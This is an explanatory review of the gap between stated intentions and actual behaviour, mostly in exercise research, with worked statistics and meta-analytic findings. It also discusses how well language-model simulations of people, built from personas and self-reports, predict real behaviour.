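# Stated intentions and actual behaviour in people and in language-model simulations of people

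## Intentions, self-reports and simulated people: the terms and measures

The intention–behaviour gap is the difference between what people intend to do and what they later do. For example, a woman recovering from an operation sincerely decides to exercise for at least 20 minutes, three times a week, for the next three months. She keeps to the plan for two weeks, but then she catches a cold, a deadline takes up her evenings, and by the third month she exercises about once a week, without ever deciding to stop. In *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb (2016) describe how people fail to act on their intentions because they forget, miss a good opportunity, neglect the necessary preparation, reconsider at the moment of acting, or drift towards a competing goal. They cite an experiment by Einstein and colleagues in which 8 per cent of young, healthy participants forgot an intended act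 after only five seconds, and 24 per cent did so when they had to divide their attention.

The gap also matters for the newer practice of simulating people with language models. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and researchers and companies now instruct such models to answer as particular people, or types of people, would. According to *Personas Are Not People* (2026), they pretest surveys, products and messages on these simulated people before asking real customers or citizens, and some propose to skip the real people. Simulated people are based mostly on what people have said about themselves. A simulation could therefore reproduce the woman's sincere plan exactly and still be wrong about what she does in her third month.

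### Five terms, one exercise plan

The woman's attitude is her evaluation of exercising, for example that it is good for her recovery but rather unpleasant. Her intention is her decision to do it. Sheeran and Webb define intentions as self-instructions and distinguish a goal intention ("get fit") from a behavioural intention, which names a particular action. Research on the gap between intention and behaviour mostly concerns behavioural intentions. Intentions also vary in strength, which Ajzen (1991), in *Theory of planned behavior*, treats as a sign of how hard a person is willing to try.

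Her self-prediction is her estimate of what she will actually do. She may intend to exercise three times a week but, going by last year, expect to manage only two. Health psychologists also call this a behavioural expectation. Questionnaires tend not to separate it clearly from intention. The sample intention item in Ajzen's guide, *Constructing a Theory of Planned Behavior Questionnaire*, begins "I intend to exercise", but the respondent marks it on a scale from "likely" to "unlikely", so the answer may be as much a forecast as a statement of resolve. Her intention and her self-prediction need not take account of how she will feel when the time comes. The US National Cancer Institute gives the example of people who say they intend to have a mammogram or a colonoscopy without fully appreciating how anxious the test will make them.

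A self-report is anything a person says about themselves in a survey or interview, including their attitudes, traits, intentions and past acts. Behaviour is what the person does. Many studies measure behaviour with another self-report. In Ajzen's design, for example, the researchers contact participants again after three months and ask whether they exercised as planned. A participant might count a brisk walk to the shops as exercise, or forget the weeks when she did none. A gym's entry log or a motion sensor would give a different figure, though not a perfect one, since the log misses a run in the park.

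Laboratory studies often measure a choice instead of everyday behaviour. A hypothetical choice, such as "how much of this $10 would you give to a stranger?", has no consequences for the person who makes it. An incentivised choice changes what the person is paid or receives. It is an act with real stakes, but people usually make it once, in front of a screen, and the stakes are small, so researchers can infer little from it about whether someone will keep up an effort for three months.

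### The theory of planned behaviour

Most research on intentions relies on the theory of planned behaviour, which the social psychologist Icek Ajzen developed from earlier work with Martin Fishbein. *The Theory of Planned Behavior* (Bosnjak, Ajzen and Schmidt, 2020) reports that more than 4,200 papers in the Web of Science database had dealt with the theory by April 2020.

In the theory, a person's beliefs about the consequences of an act form an attitude towards it. Beliefs about what other people expect and do form a perceived norm, which Ajzen calls the subjective norm. Beliefs about what will help or hinder the act form perceived behavioural control, the person's sense of being able to perform it. The woman may believe that exercise will speed her recovery, that her doctor wants her to do it, and that she will have the strength for it. Her attitude and the perceived norm shape her intention,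 and how strongly they do so depends on how much control she thinks she has. The intention immediately precedes the behaviour.

Ajzen expects people to carry out their intentions when the opportunity arises, provided they have enough actual control over the behaviour. Researchers can seldom measure actual control, so they use perceived control instead, which is an adequate substitute only to the extent that people judge their own situation correctly. Conner and Norman (2022) add in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* that an intention can predict an act only if it stays the same between the questionnaire and the moment of acting. On this account, the woman's cold reduced her control, and a change of mind in week six would have replaced the intention that the researchers measured.

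Both conditions are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to disprove, because a researcher can attribute almost any failed prediction to a lack of control or a changed intention. Researchers can distinguish these explanations from a simple failure of intention to produce behaviour only if they measure the obstacles or ask people about their intention again shortly before the act.

The theory also requires the researcher to define the behaviour by its target, action, context and time, and then word every question to match. Ajzen's example is the woman's plan, which specifies the minimum length of a session, the number of sessions a week and the three-month period. The items on attitude, norm, control and intention repeat these details, as does the question about behaviour three months later. Someone can agree that exercise is healthy and not exercise on a particular Tuesday without contradicting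 herself, because the statement doesn't specify who exercises, when or where.

Studies measure intention and behaviour in mismatched terms surprisingly often. Conner and Norman describe researchers who ask people whether they intend to meet a guideline, such as five sessions of at least 20 minutes a week, and then measure behaviour as total energy expended. Someone who takes one long run a week could expend a lot of energy and still miss the guideline. Conner and Norman warn that this mismatch can make the link between intention and behaviour look weaker or stronger than it is. The National Cancer Institute notes that the link also generally weakens when more than a few months separate the question from the behaviour.

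The rule also applies to language models. A model that says it is concerned about the climate and later books a flight for a user has not failed to carry out a stated plan. To test whether a model does what it says it will do, an experimenter has to ask it beforehand whether it would book the flight.

### Reading a table of intentions and acts

Suppose that 100 people answer a question about exercise and that researchers later record who exercised as described. The numbers here are invented.

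| | Acted | Did not act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended to act | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Did not intend to act | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

*How we are misinterpreting physical activity intention*, a paper on exercise research, gives psychologists' names for the four cells. The 40 people who intended to act and did are successful intenders, or inclined actors. The 40 who intended to act but did not are unsuccessful intenders, or inclined abstainers. The 18 who neither intended to act nor acted are disinclined abstainers, and the 2 who acted without intending to are disinclined actors.

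Intention was often not enough to produce action, since only 50 per cent of the people who intended to act did so (top row), compared with 10 per cent of those who did not intend to. But it was almost indispensable, since 40 of the 42 people who acted had intended to (first column).

Predicting that people will exercise if they intend to, and otherwise will not, gives the right answer for 58 people, made up of the 40 successful intenders and the 18 disinclined abstainers. Ignoring the questionnaire and predicting that nobody will exercise is also right for 58. Almost all the errors in the intention-based prediction come from the inclined abstainers, whom Sheeran and Webb also identify as the main source of the gap between intentions and behaviour in real data. The intention-based prediction also overestimates the group total, since 80 people intended to exercise and 42 did.

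The correlation, written r, condenses such a table into one number. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that knowing one quantity gives no help in predicting the other along a straight line. For two yes-or-no answers it comes from the four cells and the totals:

r = (40 × 18 − 40 × 2) / √(80 × 20 × 42 × 58) ≈ 0.32

Squaring the correlation gives the variance explained, here about 10 per cent. This is how much knowing people's intentions reduces the squared error of a forecast, not the share of people whose intentions determine what they do. A forecaster who gives everyone a 42 per cent chance of acting has an average squared error of 0.244. Giving intenders a 50 per cent chance and the others 10 per cent lowers the error by about a tenth, to 0.218. The questionnaire therefore improves the probability forecast, even though the number of correct yes-or-no guesses stays at 58 in 100.

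The correlation between intention and behaviour cannot reach 1 when many more people intend to act than do. If all 42 people who acted had come from the 80 intenders, r in this table would still have been only about 0.43. The correlation is also unaffected by a shortfall that is the same for everyone. If each person did exactly one exercise session a week fewer than planned, the correlation between planned and actual sessions would be 1, even though nobody kept to their plan.

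Most studies measure intention on graded scales. In the reviews that Conner and Norman summarise, intention explains between 18 and 23 per cent of the variance in behaviour. Intention and perceived control together explained 31 per cent of the variance when people reported their own behaviour, but 20 per cent when researchers measured it objectively.

### Effects, errors and baselines

Researchers cannot use a correlation alone to work out how much behaviour would change if a campaign strengthened people's intentions. Being fit, for example, may lead people both to intend to exercise and to do so, in which case a leaflet that raised unfit people's intentions might achieve little. To measure the change, researchers randomly assign people to receive an intervention or not, and compare the two groups afterwards. The difference the intervention makes is the treatment effect. To compare effects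 across studies with different units, they divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. The result is a standardised effect size, usually Cohen's d. If people who receive reminders average 2.0 sessions a week, people without reminders average 1.5, and the standard deviation is 1.25 sessions, then d is 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

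The usual measure for numerical predictions about individuals is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between predicted and actual values. In a game where each player may share a sum of money with a stranger, a simulation might predict that a player will give half. If the player gives 30 per cent, the error is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The MAE is the average of these errors over all players, and a lower MAE means more accurate predictions.

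An MAE is hard to interpret without a comparison. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides several good ones, from 1,052 US adults who played five economic games with money at stake. Random guesses produced an MAE of 0.39. Predicting the sample's average choice for every player, which requires no knowledge of any individual, produced 0.28. When participants played again about two weeks later, their choices differed from their earlier ones by an MAE of 0.21. The useful range for a simulation that claims to capture individuals' choices is therefore narrow, from 0.28 to 0.21, and an MAE of 0.27 would be a poor result because it barely improves on predicting the average for everyone.

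The repeat session measures test–retest consistency, which is how closely people repeat their own answers or choices. Some studies divide a simulation's accuracy by this consistency. If a person repeats 80 per cent of their survey answers and a simulation matches 68 per cent of them, the simulation scores 85 per cent. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief on an earlier version of the work by Park and colleagues, gives a much-quoted figure of 85 per cent, which is a ratio of this kind for answers to a social survey. It does not mean that the simulated people gave 85 per cent of the answers correctly, and it does not measure how well they predicted behaviour outside the study.

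### How researchers build a simulated person

The simplest method is a demographic prompt. The experimenter gives the model a few facts, such as age, sex, race, region and party, and asks it to answer as that person would. Millions of people fit such a list, so the model has to fill in the rest from what it has learned about such people. A persona adds a short description in prose. Park and colleagues had participants write their own, while other researchers invent them. Any description the model receives before it answers is called a persona prompt.

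Richer versions include much more information about one individual in the prompt. Park and colleagues gave the model a person's answers to a long survey, the transcript of a two-hour interview about their life and opinions (about 6,500 words on average), or both. A digital twin is a simulated person built from such data about one real individual and compared with that individual. The comparison is fair only if the answer is not already in the prompt. Park and colleagues therefore removed from the prompt each survey question they were about to ask, and when they predicted a personality trait, they removed every item on that trait.

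Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it on additional examples. In the same study, the researchers fine-tuned an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on some participants' interviews, surveys and responses, and tested it on other participants. Unlike a prompted model, a model trained this way has already learned how people in the sample tend to answer the question being tested, so the two kinds of result measure different abilities.

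Most simulations use assistants, which are models that developers have trained further to be helpful and consistent. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue for using models without that extra training. In their tests, these models came closer to the variety of real human dialogue. The researchers steer them with long life stories or samples of a person's own conversation instead of a list of traits.

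All these methods share a difficulty because, as Kang and colleagues note, text holds no direct record of what people did, only what they wrote about it. Asking a simulated person what they will do therefore tends to produce a stated intention, with the same gap between intention and behaviour that is found in people. Kang and colleagues suggest moving the simulated clock forward and asking what the person has just done. The idea is sensible, but their experiments measure the realism of dialogue and do not test it. It also relies on people's accounts of their past actions, which are self-reports too.

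### Whose words, and whose acts

Research on stated intentions and actual behaviour now involves three comparisons that are easy to confuse. One measures the intention–behaviour gap proper by comparing what a person says with what that same person does, such as the woman's questionnaire answers with her gym log.

Another comparison is between what a model says it would do and what it does. An experimenter asks a model what it would do in a situation, then puts it in that situation and records its choice. A model produces only text or other output, so an "act" here usually means output that changes something in the task, such as a move in a game, a payment or a command to another program. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in simulated story worlds, shows why this comparison needs care. It ran the same decisions with and without the character's persona. At about 75 percent of decision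 points, the model's default action already fitted the persona, so a character could seem true to its description even when the description had changed nothing. Some characters described their personas accurately in interviews but still made the decisions the model would have made without a persona.

The remaining comparison is between the simulated act and the real person's act, here the digital twin's choice and the woman's. A model can do well on the other two comparisons and still fail this one. If its output states an intention to attend three sessions a week and it then simulates attending all three, the intention and behaviour are consistent, but the prediction is wrong because the woman attended only one. Simulating one session would be correct, even though it would not match the stated intention.

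Many tests of simulated people make none of these comparisons. Instead, they check a simulated answer against the person's answer to the same survey question. *Personas Are Not People* classes both retest consistency and the prediction of withheld survey answers as checks of internal validity, because they measure only whether a simulation reproduces what someone answered on the same kind of survey. A good score on such a test is useful to a pollster, but it doesn't show whether the person, or the simulation, would act on the answer.

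The vocabulary for models is still unsettled. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies models that move through a small grid world, and uses words such as "belief" and "commitment" only to describe measured behaviour and internal representations, without implying human-like thought. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses "knowing-doing gap" and treats models' self-reports as weak evidence. "Cognitive-action gap" is looser than either term, since "cognitive" could cover knowledge, attitude, intention or self-prediction, so the following sections use the established terms.

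## Follow-up studies: how often people do what they said they intended

Most of the evidence on the intention–behaviour gap comes from follow-up studies, which psychologists call prospective studies. Researchers ask people what they intend to do, wait days, weeks or months, and then find out what they did. If researchers asked about intentions and behaviour on the same day, people might describe their plans in a way that fitted what they had already done.

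A follow-up study can show how well intentions predict behaviour, but not how much they cause it. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change* (2006), Webb and Sheeran found that when experiments raised people's intentions, their behaviour changed less than their intentions did.

### How well intentions predict behaviour

The best-known summary of follow-up studies is a 2002 synthesis by the psychologist Paschal Sheeran, which combined ten earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others). *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues, 2015) reports that the synthesis covered 422 studies and 82,107 participants, and that intentions explained 28 per cent of the variance in behaviour on average. The correlation was 0.53, which counts as large in psychology, but it reduces the typical error in predicting one person's behaviour by only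 about 15 per cent, compared with predicting the average for everyone.

Later reviews found a weaker link. Conner and Norman report that intentions explain 18 to 23 per cent of the variance in behaviour, which corresponds to correlations between 0.42 and 0.48. Exercise is towards the bottom of that range, at 18 per cent in one large review and 20 per cent in another. Other papers give higher figures for exercise. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross-section*, give 23 to 28 per cent. *How we are misinterpreting physical activity intention* gives 33 per cent and cites the same 2011 review from which Conner and Norman take their 20 per cent. The 20 per cent figure is more credible, because Conner and Norman also report that review's correlation for exercise, 0.45, and its square is 0.20. The reviews cover different studies and behaviours, so the drop since 2002 does not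 mean that people have become less reliable.

The most recent large meta-analysis, Yang, Li and Liu's *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (2025), covers only exercise. It combined 109 samples totalling 47,548 people and found a correlation of 0.41 between intention and exercise, which means intention explained 17 per cent of the variance. It also reports 28 per cent from a separate statistical model, but that figure is inconsistent with the correlation. Studies did not need a follow-up to be included, so some of the correlations may link intentions to exercise that people reported at the same time.

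The correlation also varied greatly between samples. It was −0.04 in a Korean sample and 0.77 in one from Singapore, and chance accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation. The average was 0.53 among university students, 0.31 among people over 60 and 0.18 among people on low incomes, though the last figure comes from only two samples. Results still varied widely within most of these groups, so the overall average of 0.41 can't be assumed to hold in a new population without checking it there.

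### Who fails to do what they intended

To find out how many people kept to their intentions, which a correlation does not show, researchers sort participants into four groups, according to whether they intended to act and whether they did. Rhodes and de Bruijn (2013), in *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap*, did this for ten studies with 3,899 people, using public health guidelines on exercise as the threshold. Feil and colleagues updated the analysis in 2023 with 25 samples and 29,600 people.

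| Share of all participants | Rhodes and de Bruijn | Feil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to act and did | 42% | 38.7% |
| Intended to act but did not | 36% | 33.0% |
| Did not intend to act and did not | 21% | 26.0% |
| Did not intend to act but did | 2% | 4.2% |

The columns add up to slightly more than 100 per cent, as can happen when researchers average each cell separately across studies. The gap is the number of people who intended to act but did not, divided by the number who intended to act. For the 2013 figures that is 36 / (36 + 42), or 46 per cent. The paper's main result is also 46 per cent, although the figure in its closing statement is 48. The same calculation gives 46 per cent for the update, where Feil and colleagues report 47.6. Sheeran's 2002 review had found a similar gap across studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening. In the median study, 47 per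 cent of people who intended to act did not, and 7 per cent of people who did not intend to act did so.

Even specialists misread these tables, because each cell is a percentage of all participants, not of those who intended to act. Conner and Norman write that 42 per cent of intenders and 2 per cent of non-intenders acted in the 2013 analysis. The correct figures are 54 per cent (42/78) and 9 per cent (2/23). *How we are misinterpreting physical activity intention* gives an intender's chance of acting as 46 per cent, which is the share of intenders who did not act.

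People who intended to exercise but did not made up 36 of the 38 percentage points of mismatch in the 2013 figures. This is partly because most participants intended to exercise, but intenders were also far more likely to act against their intention. If the two groups had been the same size, with the same failure rates, intenders would still have accounted for 84 per cent of the mismatches. People who intend to exercise need time, effort and an opportunity, while those who don't can simply carry on as before. The imbalance may therefore be smaller, or reversed, for things people do on impulse despite intending not to, such as snacking.

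A "no" predicts behaviour much more reliably than a "yes". In the 2013 data, 91 per cent of the people who did not intend to exercise at the recommended level did not do so, while only slightly more than half of those who intended to did. Predicting that everyone will do as they intend is right for 62 per cent of participants, compared with 56 per cent for predicting that nobody will reach the recommended level. Relying on intentions also overestimates the share of people who reach that level, giving 77 per cent when the actual figure was 44 per cent.

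*How we are misinterpreting physical activity intention* shows why the correlation between intention and exercise is a poor guide to how people depart from their intentions. The researchers generated two artificial datasets, both with a correlation of 0.49. In the dataset with bell-shaped distributions, 16 per cent of people had a high intention but exercised little, and 22 per cent had a low intention but exercised a lot. In the dataset that copied the lopsided distributions of real studies, the shares were 30 and 4 per cent.

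Some of the people who did not follow through may never have intended to. The National Cancer Institute notes that intentions predict behaviour especially poorly when the behaviour is socially desirable, as exercise and cancer screening are. Follow-up studies cannot distinguish a participant who ticked "agree" to please the researcher from one who meant it and failed to act. The difference does not matter for a forecast, but advice on carrying out plans would not help a participant who never had one.

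### Strength, experience and control

People with stronger intentions are more likely to act on them, but the likelihood does not rise evenly. Conner and Norman reanalysed a study of almost 1,000 adults who had rated their intention to exercise at the recommended level on a scale from 1 to 7. A month later, the participants reported how many of the past four weeks they had reached that level, and only those who had reached it in all four counted as having acted. Nobody who had marked 1 or 2 succeeded. The success rate was 9 per cent at point 3, 17 per cent at the neutral midpoint, 28 per cent at point 5, 33 per cent at point 6 and 51 per cent at point 7. The rate therefore rose more between points 6 and 7 than between the midpoint and point 6, but about half of those who marked 7 still fell short.

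Past behaviour can strengthen or weaken the link between intention and action. Sheeran and colleagues proposed that the link is strongest at moderate levels of past behaviour (an inverted U), and Sheeran and Webb report findings that support this. Someone who has never been to a gym has little basis for a realistic plan, and a few months of experience make her intention firmer. After several years she may go every Tuesday out of habit, whatever she says she intends that week. This would explain why exercise studies disagree. In the 14 tests that Conner and Norman tally, past behaviour or habit strengthened the link in 4 and weakened it in 7.

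The theory of planned behaviour also implies that people who feel able to do something are more likely to act on their intention to do it. The evidence somewhat supports this. Conner and Norman cite an analysis of 36 tests in which the slope linking intention to behaviour was 0.56 among people with high perceived control, 0.49 at an average level and 0.42 among people with low perceived control. The margins of error for the high and low groups overlap. Sheeran and Webb consider the evidence inconsistent, perhaps because people tend to overestimate how difficult a behaviour is, which makes their perceived control a poor measure of their actual control.

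Rhodes, Cox and Sayar (2022), in *What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap*, add other factors that affect the link between intending to exercise and doing it, including commitment, the absence of competing goals, expected regret, and seeing oneself as a person who exercises.

Much of this work uses linear models that estimate the behaviour of people who are almost absent from the data. Hardly anyone exercises without intending to, so a study of habit contains few people with a strong habit and a weak intention, but the models still predict how such people would behave. *How we are misinterpreting physical activity intention* simulated data with realistic distributions and found that the correlation between intention and exercise was 0.63 at high perceived control, 0.34 at average control and 0.58 at low control. No theory predicts that pattern, and the paper attributes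 it to the lopsided data. The seven-point results do not depend on such a model, because they are simple percentages.

### Changed intentions and unkept intentions

Stability over time is the best sign that someone will act on an intention, according to Sheeran and Webb. Researchers measure it by asking the same question at least twice before the behaviour is due. Across seven studies of exercise that Conner and Norman describe, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 when intentions were stable (36 per cent of the variance) and 0.27 when they were not (7 per cent). Sheeran and Webb also report evidence on other factors, such as expected regret and previous experience, which seem to help people act by keeping their intentions stable.

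The finding matters because researchers who ask about intentions only at the start cannot distinguish people who changed their minds from people who failed to do what they still intended. Suppose the woman with the exercise plan changes her mind in week six and does no exercise in week eight. Another patient still means to exercise on the morning of the session, but forgets her kit and goes home. With only an early questionnaire, both women count as having intended to exercise and failed. With a second questionnaire just before the session, the first woman would count as having neither intended to exercise nor done so, and only the second would still count as having failed to act on her intention.

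Even stable intentions correlate with behaviour at only 0.60, which leaves 64 per cent of the variance unexplained. Unless poor measurement accounts for nearly all of the remainder, changes of mind cannot be the whole explanation, and many people must keep an intention without carrying it out. People's own explanations support this. Prestwich and colleagues cite a study of women who had intended to examine their breasts for lumps and had not done so, in which 70 per cent said they had forgotten. People can forget an intention without changing their minds. In another study, 45 per cent of people who had failed to exercise as intended said they were too busy, which is harder to classify because they may have given up the plan or only postponed it.

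The comparison between stable and unstable intentions is also limited because nobody assigned people to either group. People with stable intentions may have more regular working hours or more experience of exercise. Repeated questioning can also affect the result. Conner and Norman describe a study in which questions about expected regret made intentions better predictors of recorded visits to a sports centre.

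### What the measurements add and remove

Nearly all of this research relies on what people say they did. Hagger, Hamilton and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Habit and Intention on Behavior*, pooled 267 studies. Of the 253 that measured present or past behaviour, 238 used self-reports and only 19 used other measures, such as motion sensors, electronic pill dispensers or electricity meters (a few used both). Intentions predicted self-reported behaviour better than behaviour measured in other ways. For exercise, Conner and Norman report that intention and perceived control together explained 26 per cent of the variance in self-reports and 12 per cent in objective measures.

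Exaggeration by participants explains only part of that difference. A motion sensor records all movement, including housework and walking to the bus, while the question may have been only about planned exercise. The link with sensor data could therefore be weaker partly because the question and the sensor cover different activities. Official and commercial records of voting, purchases or gym entries provide a better test when they cover exactly the act participants were asked about.

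Random error in the questionnaires seems to be a minor problem. Correcting for it in the 2011 review raised the average correlation only from 0.40 to 0.43.

The cut-off for counting someone as an intender matters more. In Conner and Norman's seven-point data, 65 per cent of intenders failed when everyone above the midpoint counted as an intender, but 49 per cent failed when only those at point 7 did. The rule for success was also strict, since a participant who reached the recommended level in three weeks out of four counted as a failure. Rhodes and de Bruijn used public health guidelines, which have the advantage that someone who falls one session short of an ambitious plan does not count as a failure if they are still active enough to benefit. But the resulting 46 per cent is the share who missed the guideline after intending to meet it, and does not measure how far people fell short of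 their own plans.

Timing is another problem. Jekauc and colleagues criticise studies that ask about exercising regularly over the next six months and then count the minutes of activity in a single week, which may fall during a holiday or an illness. Hagger and colleagues found no difference in the strength of the intention–behaviour link between studies with follow-ups of up to four weeks and studies with longer ones, although one would expect predictions to get worse over time. Their comparison is too coarse to settle the matter, because it groups five-week follow-ups with those of a year or more.

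### Whether the usual designs misdescribe the gap

Jekauc and colleagues go further and argue that better questions and cut-offs would not be enough. The gap lies within one person, but psychologists mostly study it by comparing people with one another. Two common approaches are to treat the gap as the variance in behaviour that intention leaves unexplained and to use the four-cell table. Jekauc and colleagues think both lead researchers to apply a pattern found across a group to the individuals in it.

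That step is valid only if the process is ergodic, which means that the averages and variation across people at one moment match those within one person over time. The same process must operate in everyone and must not change over time. An invented example shows how this can fail. Anna plans six exercise sessions one week and manages three, then plans four and manages five. Beth plans two and manages none, then plans one and does it. Anna plans more than Beth and exercises more, so intention predicts exercise across the two women, but each woman exercises more in the week when she plans less.

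*Beyond the cross-section* is a conceptual paper with no new data, but it cites studies in which people answered questions every day. In one, about half of the variance in intentions to exercise, and more than three quarters of the variance in daily activity, came from changes within individuals rather than differences between them. In another, the within-person share was 71 per cent for daily intentions and 60 per cent for daily step counts. The link between intention and activity also varied with the time of day and was weaker at weekends. In a study of more than 7,000 adults, healthier people were more active than others, but when a person's own health declined, their activity tended to increase afterwards.

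One recommendation is to measure how the gap between intention and behaviour changes over time. For example, researchers would ask people each day from Monday to Friday whether they intend to go to Friday's fitness class, record who attends, and fit a separate model to each person where the data allow. The question would then be about the same act that researchers record, and the daily answers would show when an intention weakened.

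The criticism is sound for any claim about when a particular person will act. A correlation of 0.41 across people does not show whether the woman will exercise more in the weeks when she feels determined. The criticism applies less strongly to the four-cell table, which compares each participant's intention with their own behaviour, although only once. A general question may also still be useful despite large daily variation, since someone's step count can differ greatly between Sunday and Monday while her monthly total stays predictable. The paper does not test whether daily questions would forecast next month's exercise better than one good question asked today. Such a test would be the most direct way to settle the practical side of the dispute.

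Sheeran and Webb defend intention as a predictor of differences in behaviour between people, pointing out that it works better than attitudes, social norms, confidence in one's ability, perceived risk or personality. This can be true even though people fail to act on their intentions nearly half the time, because the other predictors are weaker still. If a researcher wants to predict which members of a group will exercise, and can ask each of them only one question about their state of mind, the best question is whether they intend to.

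The comparison leaves out past behaviour. In the analysis by Hagger and colleagues, habit and intention together explained 18 per cent of the variance in behaviour, and adding past behaviour raised this to 24 per cent. Past behaviour had a large effect, only about a quarter of which passed through measured habit. Past behaviour may predict well because it reflects any lasting cause, such as a regular free evening or a gym near work, including causes that no questionnaire measures.

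## Experiments that strengthen intentions or add plans

A correlation between intention and exercise does not show that the intention made any difference, because a lasting circumstance such as a regular free evening can raise both. Behaviour can also influence intention, since someone who already goes to the gym twice a week will usually say that she intends to go next week. Controlling for past behaviour deals with part of this problem. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, report an average correlation between intention and later behaviour of 0.42 across 465 studies, but only 0.22 across the 239 studies that controlled for past behaviour. Even the lower figure does not establish a cause, because a new job with shorter hours might raise both a person's intentions and her exercise next month without having affected her exercise last month.

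Experiments avoid this difficulty by randomly choosing who receives a treatment meant to strengthen intentions, such as a talk about the dangers of inactivity. The treated and control groups then contain similar numbers of people with free evenings or new jobs.

### What happens when intentions get stronger

In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change*, Webb and Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that had significantly strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36. If both follow a bell-shaped distribution, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75 per cent of the control group, but did more of the behaviour than about 64 per cent.

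Later reviews looked at particular behaviours. Rhodes and Dickau (2012), in *Experimental evidence for the intention-behavior relationship in the physical activity domain*, analysed 11 experiments on exercise, and McDermott and colleagues (2016) analysed 25 on exercise or healthy eating. Conner and Norman give these averages:

| Experiments | Change in intention (d) | Change in behaviour (d) |
|---|---|---|
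| 47 on many behaviours | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 15 others, with no significant change in intention | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 11 on exercise | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 25 on exercise or healthy eating | 0.64 | 0.41 |

The experiments support the view that intentions affect behaviour. Those that raised intentions more also tended to change behaviour more. The correlation between the two effects was 0.57 in the 2006 analysis and 0.50 for exercise.

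Behaviour would change less than intention, as it did in these experiments, even if the correlations in follow-up studies did not exaggerate the effect of intentions. If the 0.53 correlation in Sheeran's 2002 synthesis were entirely causal, raising intentions by 0.66 standard deviations should change behaviour by about 0.35, almost exactly what the experiments found. For exercise, a correlation of 0.45 implies a change of about 0.20, and the experiments found 0.15. With only 11 experiments, that difference could be due to chance.

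The 15 experiments that hardly changed intentions are a bigger problem for the theory, because behaviour still changed by 0.20. The treatments probably worked in other ways, such as by increasing people's confidence that they could perform the behaviour. If the treatments in the other 47 experiments had the same additional effect, the extra 0.59 in intention would account for only 0.16 of the change in behaviour, about half of what the correlation implies. This estimate is rough, because the two sets of experiments may have differed in other respects. It may also be too low, because choosing experiments with a significant rise in intention favours those in which chance exaggerated the rise, and this makes the effect of intention on behaviour look weaker than it is.

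Rhodes and Dickau concluded that the link between intention and exercise might be too weak to have practical value. Its value depends on how it is used. An effect of 0.15 could justify sending a cheap message to a million people, but a doctor who has persuaded one patient to intend to exercise cannot expect that patient to exercise much more.

Experiments that change attitudes have similar results. Conner and Norman describe a 2016 meta-analysis of 87 treatments that improved attitudes by 0.47, intentions by 0.48 and behaviour by 0.38. The change in intentions accounted for only part of the change in behaviour. The treatments worked better when they encouraged people to do something than when they asked them to stop. They also had less effect on frequent health-protecting behaviour, such as eating well, than on occasional acts such as cancer screening. One likely reason is that people must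 act on an intention to eat well at every meal, which gives them more chances to fail than a single screening does.

### Between deciding and doing

The woman with the exercise plan can fail before a session begins. She may forget, as even young and healthy people do within seconds when distracted. She may also miss the right moment. According to Sheeran and Webb, this is especially likely when opportunities are brief or rare, or when the person hasn't chosen among several ways to act. The pool may close while she is still deciding whether to swim, run or go to the gym. Some acts also need preparation. People who strongly intend to use a condom, for example, do not always make sure that they have one or that their partner agrees.

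People may also reconsider their intentions. Those who make plans when they are calm and well fed tend to underestimate how hunger, fear or sexual arousal will affect them later, and people generally give too much weight to immediate drawbacks and pleasures. Others keep the intention but procrastinate, which happens more often among people low in conscientiousness and with unpleasant tasks.

Other problems arise once someone has started. Another goal can get in the way, such as seeing a friend instead of going to the gym, sometimes without the person noticing its effect. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb cite, subtly bringing to mind the goal of moving fast made people less likely to carry out their intention to drive safely. Feelings can interfere too. Patients who worried about an upcoming psychotherapy appointment were more likely to miss it, despite strong intentions to attend.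 People who are making good progress also sometimes ease off before they reach their goal.

Fatigue is a plausible reason why people fail to act on their intentions, but the best-known theory about it is disputed. According to that theory, using self-control on one task leaves people with less of it for the next, which psychologists call ego depletion. In two studies, people's intentions to limit food or alcohol did not predict how much they consumed after a tiring self-control task. Sheeran and Webb acknowledge that researchers disagree about the size and meaning of the effect, so these studies are weak evidence that tiredness breaks the link between intention and behaviour.

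Many people also avoid checking their progress. Few regularly look at their bank balance or energy use, or track what they eat. Sheeran and Webb call this the "ostrich problem" and attribute it to a wish to keep a favourable view of oneself. In a meta-analysis of 138 interventions that they cite, treatments that made people check their progress much more often (d = 1.98) changed behaviour by d = 0.40. The effect was larger when people wrote their progress down or made it public.

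Most studies of these failures examine only one at a time, so they show that forgetting or worry can prevent people from acting, but not how much of the intention–behaviour gap each explains. People's own explanations are not conclusive, partly because "I forgot" is easier to admit than "I didn't feel like it". Interventions that target one failure are better evidence. For example, the results on monitoring suggest that some people had been failing because they lost track of their progress, although keeping a diary may also strengthen their motivation.

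### Habit alongside intention

A habit is a learned link between a situation and an act, so that the situation prompts the act with little or no thought. Habit can keep a regular gym-goer going, but it can also keep people from doing what they intend. Someone who always sits down on the sofa after work may do so even when she planned to do something else.

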